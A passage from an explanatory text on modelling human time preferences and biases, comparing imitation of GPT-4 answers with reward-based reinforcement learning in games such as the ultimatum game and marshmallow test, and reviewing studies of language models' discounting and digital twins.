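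Because demonstrations from people are expensive, Coletta and colleagues use answers from the language model GPT-4 instead. They assume that a language model trained on so much human writing is an implicit model of human behaviour. For each situation, they give GPT-4 a role, describe the choice and ask it to finish a sentence such as "Jerry decides to". They collect ten answers per situation and train a small neural network until its action probabilities match the frequencies of the answers. The network's outputs are labelled Q-values, but no reward is used to calculate them. With so few situations, a table of the frequencies would work equally well.

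### Jerry and the ten dollars

In the ultimatum game, a proposer offers a responder part of $10. If the responder accepts, both keep their shares, and otherwise both get nothing. Someone who cares only about money accepts any positive offer. In the role of "a human called Jerry", GPT-4 always rejected $1, accepted $2 in two answers out of ten and $3 in nine out of ten, and almost always accepted higher offers. These results are close to those of the human studies that Coletta and colleagues cite, in which people often turn down offers below $3.

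The researchers then let a simulated proposer learn which offer paid best. It settled on offering $2 and keeping $8. This is odd, because at these acceptance rates that offer would earn it $1.60 on average, while offering $3 would earn it $6.30.

The answers were stranger for a different role, "Jerry who cares a lot about fairness". This Jerry rejected an equal split six times out of ten, rejected every offer from $6 to $9, and always accepted the full $10.

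A reward function can describe the ordinary Jerry just as well, so the ultimatum game is not evidence against reward design. Suppose Jerry dislikes inequality and values an offer at its dollar amount minus 50 cents for each dollar by which the proposer's share is larger. An offer of $2 is worth 2 − 3 = −1, and an offer of $3 is worth 3 − 2 = 1. With α = 2, the Boltzmann rule gives acceptance rates of 12 and 88 per cent, compared with GPT-4's 20 and 90 per cent.

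### Waiting for a second sweet

The next game imitates the Stanford marshmallow experiment, in which a child can eat one treat now or wait for two. GPT-4 played a child called Janice, and its willingness to wait depended on her age:

| Janice's age | Waits 2 hours | Waits 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 20% |
| 3 | 20% | 80% |
| 4 | 100% | 100% |
| 5 | 100% | 100% |

For comparison, Coletta and colleagues trained ordinary reinforcement learning agents whose reward was the number of sweets. A patient agent waits for two sweets, while an agent with γ = 0.3 takes one immediately because two sweets later are worth only 0.6 of a sweet now. Any γ below 0.5 has the same effect.

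The researchers object that nobody knows which γ corresponds to which age. This is a real problem, but GPT-4's answers could help solve it. With α = 5, an agent with γ = 0.36 waits 20 per cent of the time, as often as the three-year-old Janice in the two-hour version.

The human evidence comes from a 1970 study in which Walter Mischel and Ebbe Ebbesen tested 32 children aged 3 to 8. Most of the children did not wait when they could see both rewards, but about 75 per cent waited when both were out of sight. The prompts don't specify whether Janice can see the sweets, and the study included no two-year-olds. The study therefore supports the general idea that many young children struggle to wait, but not the percentages in the table.

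### Double or nothing

In the third game, a player has just won or lost a $5 bet and can add another $5 bet, whose odds favour the winner or are even. Someone who maximises expected money accepts a favourable bet and declines an unfavourable one. Prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of choice under risk, predicts that people avoid risk when they are ahead and seek it when they are behind. It replaces the value of money with a curve that is steeper for losses, and replaces probabilities with distorted weights. With the standard human parameters, which Coletta and colleagues also use, the theory's predictions are:

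| Chance that the first winner wins again | GPT-4 as winner accepts | Prospect theory: winner | GPT-4 as loser accepts | Prospect theory: loser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 30% | Declines | 100% | Accepts |
| 0.6 | 50% | Declines | 100% | Accepts |
| 0.7 | 100% | Declines | 60% | Declines |
| 0.8 | 100% | Accepts | 0% | Declines |
| 0.9 | 100% | Accepts | 0% | Declines |

The agreement is good except at 0.7. But the comparison agent is itself a reinforcement learning agent with a modified reward and modified probabilities. The game shows that modellers who use imitation don't have to choose the formula, but it doesn't show that the formula fails.

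### Procrastination is within reach of standard methods

The fourth game is the report with a four-day deadline, where each day of delay means the student misses a better film. GPT-4 played students with different grade averages and named the day each would write the report. Students with higher grades wrote earlier. Coletta and colleagues compare this with a study of 379 undergraduates, in which those who procrastinated more had lower grades. However, their prompt describes the grade average as a measure of commitment to academic work, which comes close to stating the expected result. With a ten-day deadline, students with higher grades were still less likely to leave the report to the last day, but they were no longer more likely to write it on the first.

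The comparison agent had γ = 1 and no present bias, so it always wrote on day 1. The paper presents this as a limit of the usual approach and says it is unclear how to adapt standard reinforcement learning to quasi-hyperbolic discounting. Unmodified Q-learning cannot do it, but backward induction with one extra number per state solves this deadline problem, as shown earlier. The paper's own appendix calculates that a sophisticated student with β = 0.4 writes on day 2. A naive student writes on day 1 if β is above 0.5 and on day 4 if it is below, so a modeller can produce both punctual students and procrastinators by changing only β.

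GPT-4's answers also don't show the inconsistency that makes procrastination hard to model. GPT-4 names a day for writing the report only once, so it never plans to write it tomorrow and then puts it off again when tomorrow comes. None of the four games gives the same simulated person the same choice well in advance and again when it is imminent, so none can reveal a preference reversal.

### Ten answers and a famous experiment

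The samples are too small for precise estimates. If GPT-4 accepts an offer in two answers out of ten, the 95 per cent confidence interval for its true acceptance rate runs from about 3 to 56 per cent. The spread of answers also doesn't measure how much people differ, because the answers vary when GPT-4 picks words partly at random, and the modeller controls how much through a setting called temperature.

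GPT-4's training data may also have included descriptions of the experiments. To test whether it was just recalling them, Coletta and colleagues changed the marshmallow game. Playing five-year-old Janice, GPT-4 took one sweet immediately when the alternative was two bitter melons in two hours, and did the same when it was two sweets in two years. Those sensible answers suggest it was doing more than recalling the experiments. But Janice was also willing to wait two months for a second sweet, and a version of her who disliked bitter food waited two hours for a second bitter melon, hoping to trade both for something sweet.

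The researchers argue that memorised human behaviour is not a problem, because the aim is to reproduce human behaviour. This is reasonable for experiments that people have already done, but a simulation is most useful for experiments that have not been done, where there are no results to memorise.

*Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (2025) includes a chatbot's explanation of its answers to a task about delayed money. The chatbot described the task as a classic experiment and its answers as a simulation of how a human would likely respond, based on training data that includes studies of delayed gratification. This explanation may be wrong about how the model works, but it illustrates how recognisable these tasks are.

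### Are language models as impatient as people?

Newer language models don't reliably reproduce people's time preferences. Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, gave small Qwen3 models a standard questionnaire with 27 choices between sooner and later payments. The answers implied a hyperbolic discount rate k below 0.005 per day, compared with about 0.013 for people. At the human rate, $100 in 30 days is worth about $72 now, compared with about $92 for a model with a k of 0.003. Step-by-step reasoning made a 4-billion-parameter model more present-biased and an 8-billion-parameter model more patient.

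The smaller model also chose a payment ten years away about half the time when only money arriving within a few years could count, and its choice depended largely on the order of the options. Several leading models avoided this mistake at least 95 per cent of the time, so it is not a general limit of language models.

*Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade et al., 2026) found an even less human pattern in a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with reasoning switched on. The longer the delay, the less extra money it took for the model to choose waiting. An 8-billion-parameter version needed more money for longer delays, but it hardly discounted rewards after short ones. The smaller model also showed little loss aversion, and its selling price for an object was lower than its buying price, whereas people usually set a higher selling price.

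In several model families, reasoning brought choices closer to maximising expected value. This is useful when a model gives advice but a disadvantage when it simulates biased people.

A modeller can try to restore the bias with instructions, but these tend to have too strong an effect. When Tak and colleagues told models to feel mild fear, the models never gambled. Fear makes people more cautious, but rarely to that extent. The Jerry who cared so much about fairness that he refused $9 may be another example of an instruction having too strong an effect.

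The simulated "average person" may also change when one model replaces another, even if the prompt stays the same. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) tested twelve models on investment choices and found that all avoided risk, but to different degrees. Changing the order of the options, or adding a third that was clearly worse, could change how strongly a model preferred one of the others.

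### Copies of particular people

The largest test at the level of individuals is *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025). A digital twin here is a language model that uses a real person's earlier answers to predict how that person will answer a new question. The earlier answers come from *Twin-2K-500* (2025), a dataset of more than 2,000 people who each answered over 500 questions, including tests of their discount rate and present bias. Peng and colleagues invited these people to join 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, and gave their twins the same questions.

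| Information given to the model | Accuracy | Correlation with people's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Over 500 earlier answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| Demographic details only | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| Random answers, with no model | 0.629 | 0.001 |

Accuracy is 1 minus the average error as a share of the answer scale, which is why random answers score so high. Correlation measures how well the twins' predictions track differences between people. Suppose two people answer 2 and 4 on a seven-point scale. Predicting 3 for both is off by one point each time, and so is predicting 3 and 5, but only the second pair of predictions puts the two people in the right order. Personal data mostly improved correlation. Newer base models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, did not improve the results overall.

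The twins' answers also varied less than people's did for 154 of the 164 outcomes. The twins' mean answer differed from the human mean by 0.35 standard deviations on average, so the method had trouble matching groups as well as individuals.

Several of the studies tested biases directly. The twins did not show two well-known effects in which adding an option changes people's choice between the others. They showed a strong default effect, the tendency to stay with a preselected option, in a classic experiment but not in a newly designed one. Peng and colleagues suspect that the classic experiment's published result had leaked into the training data. This is the best evidence that success on a famous experiment, such as the marshmallow test, is a poor guide to how a model will do on a new one.

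The outcomes range across politics, creativity and luxury goods, so the study is not mainly a test of time preference. Part of the problem is that people are hard to predict. A conventional statistical model with the same personal data, trained on up to 650 people's answers to each new question, still had a correlation below 0.29.

### Matching averages, different paths

A model can match a group's average for the wrong reasons. *Similar aggregate but divergent disaggregate responses in human and AI* (Tao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared 60 people with two language models, DeepSeek-v3.2 and Qwen3-Max, in a repeated game about parcel delivery. Each participant had an assigned cost for every day of waiting. Without incentives, nearly everyone chose the faster delivery. The researchers then introduced credits, which participants gained by choosing slow delivery and lost by choosing fast.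 They settled the balance only after 20 simulated days, rewarding a positive balance and penalising a negative one at twice the rate.

The share of fast deliveries fell from 99 to 46 per cent among people, from nearly 100 to 51 per cent for DeepSeek and from 98 to 45 per cent for Qwen. These similar averages alone could mislead a researcher into thinking the models were good substitutes, because people adjusted gradually and incompletely over the rounds, while each model's choices followed a different pattern. The models also differed from people in how participants with high, medium and low waiting costs responded.

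Learning may explain some of this. *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns* (2025) found that language models making repeated choices relied mainly on the last few outcomes and neglected rare events even more than people do. A modeller interested in habits or repeated procrastination should therefore compare whole sequences of choices, not just averages.

### Investors with a low discount factor

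The alternative to imitation is to keep the reward and change the planner. *Limited or Biased* (Liu, Dwarakanath and colleagues, 2024) does this for investors in a simulated stock market. The researchers had few demonstrations to imitate because records of individual investors' trades are usually confidential.

Every investor receives the same reward, the change in the value of their portfolio each minute. The investors differ in how they plan:

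- **Bounded investors** choose by the Boltzmann rule, so they make random errors.
- **Myopic investors** have a low γ.
- **Prospect-biased investors** distort both probabilities and the value of gains and losses.
- **Optimists and pessimists** learn from a model of the market that makes good outcomes seem too likely or too unlikely.

Liu and colleagues recognise that hyperbolic discounting describes people better than a low γ does, but they use a low γ because it works with standard algorithms. They decided against Fedus and colleagues' method because it needs more computation and its training can be unstable.

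They compared a myopic investor with γ = 0.1 and a rational one with γ = 0.99 on a day when the price rose steadily apart from a temporary drop of 1 per cent. During the drop, the myopic investor placed 0.41 buy orders for every sell order, compared with 0.94 for the rational investor. It did nothing in only 1 per cent of its decisions during that period, compared with 34 per cent for the rational investor. The myopic investor sold many shares at the low price and ended the day with a much smaller profit.

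The researchers connect this to myopic loss aversion, in which people who watch short-term losses too closely abandon a long-term investment. But the myopic investor's reward treats gains and losses alike, and the investor has no long-term plan to abandon. With one-minute steps, a γ of 0.1 gives a profit five minutes away a weight of 0.00001, which models extreme short-sightedness rather than someone who intends to hold shares for years and then panics. The test also used one artificial price path and no real investor's trades.

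Even so, this approach allows experiments that imitation does not. Liu and colleagues could change one bias at a time and put the investor in a different market. They found that myopic investors made it harder to trade shares without moving the price, while investors' random errors made trading easier but prices less accurate. An imitated policy has no separate setting for myopia, so a modeller who wanted a less myopic investor would need new demonstrations.

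### What a good copy leaves out

Imitation often predicts individual actions best, as it did in Kim and colleagues' two games. This is unsurprising, since the program is trained specifically to predict actions, without having to fit them to a goal.

The imitator lost its advantage when the models played whole episodes by themselves. SC-AIRL's success rate was slightly closer to each person's, with an average gap of 0.178 compared with the imitator's 0.190 for crossing roads, and 0.119 compared with 0.141 on the highway. One possible reason is that small errors take an imitator into situations that people rarely entered, where it has few examples to copy.

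An accurate copy of a person's behaviour also doesn't reveal what the person wants. As in the gym example, a naive hyperbolic discounter can behave exactly like someone who enjoys owning a membership and dislikes exercise. An assistant should offer the naive person help with getting to the gym and leave the other one alone, but it can't tell them apart from the copied policy.

New conditions cause a similar problem. If the gym introduces the binding contract, nobody in the demonstrations will have faced it. A neural network will still produce a probability of signing, but its estimate depends on how it happens to extrapolate from its training data. A hyperbolic model's prediction may also be wrong, but the modeller can trace it to particular assumptions and test them.

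This limit only partly applies to a language model, because a modeller can describe the contract to it and ask for a prediction. The answer may be a useful first guess. In Peng and colleagues' studies, the conventional statistical model needed about 180 people's answers to a new question to match the twins' correlation. But the twins failed to show the default effect in a new experiment, which is a reason to check such guesses with real people, especially when the prediction concerns a bias.

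Another remedy Coletta and colleagues suggest for situations without demonstrations is to train the agent first by ordinary reinforcement learning and then by imitation. The first stage again requires a reward and a discount factor. Where demonstrations are missing, the agent may keep what it learned in that stage. It would then procrastinate in the situations someone had asked GPT-4 about and plan like an exponential maximiser in the rest.
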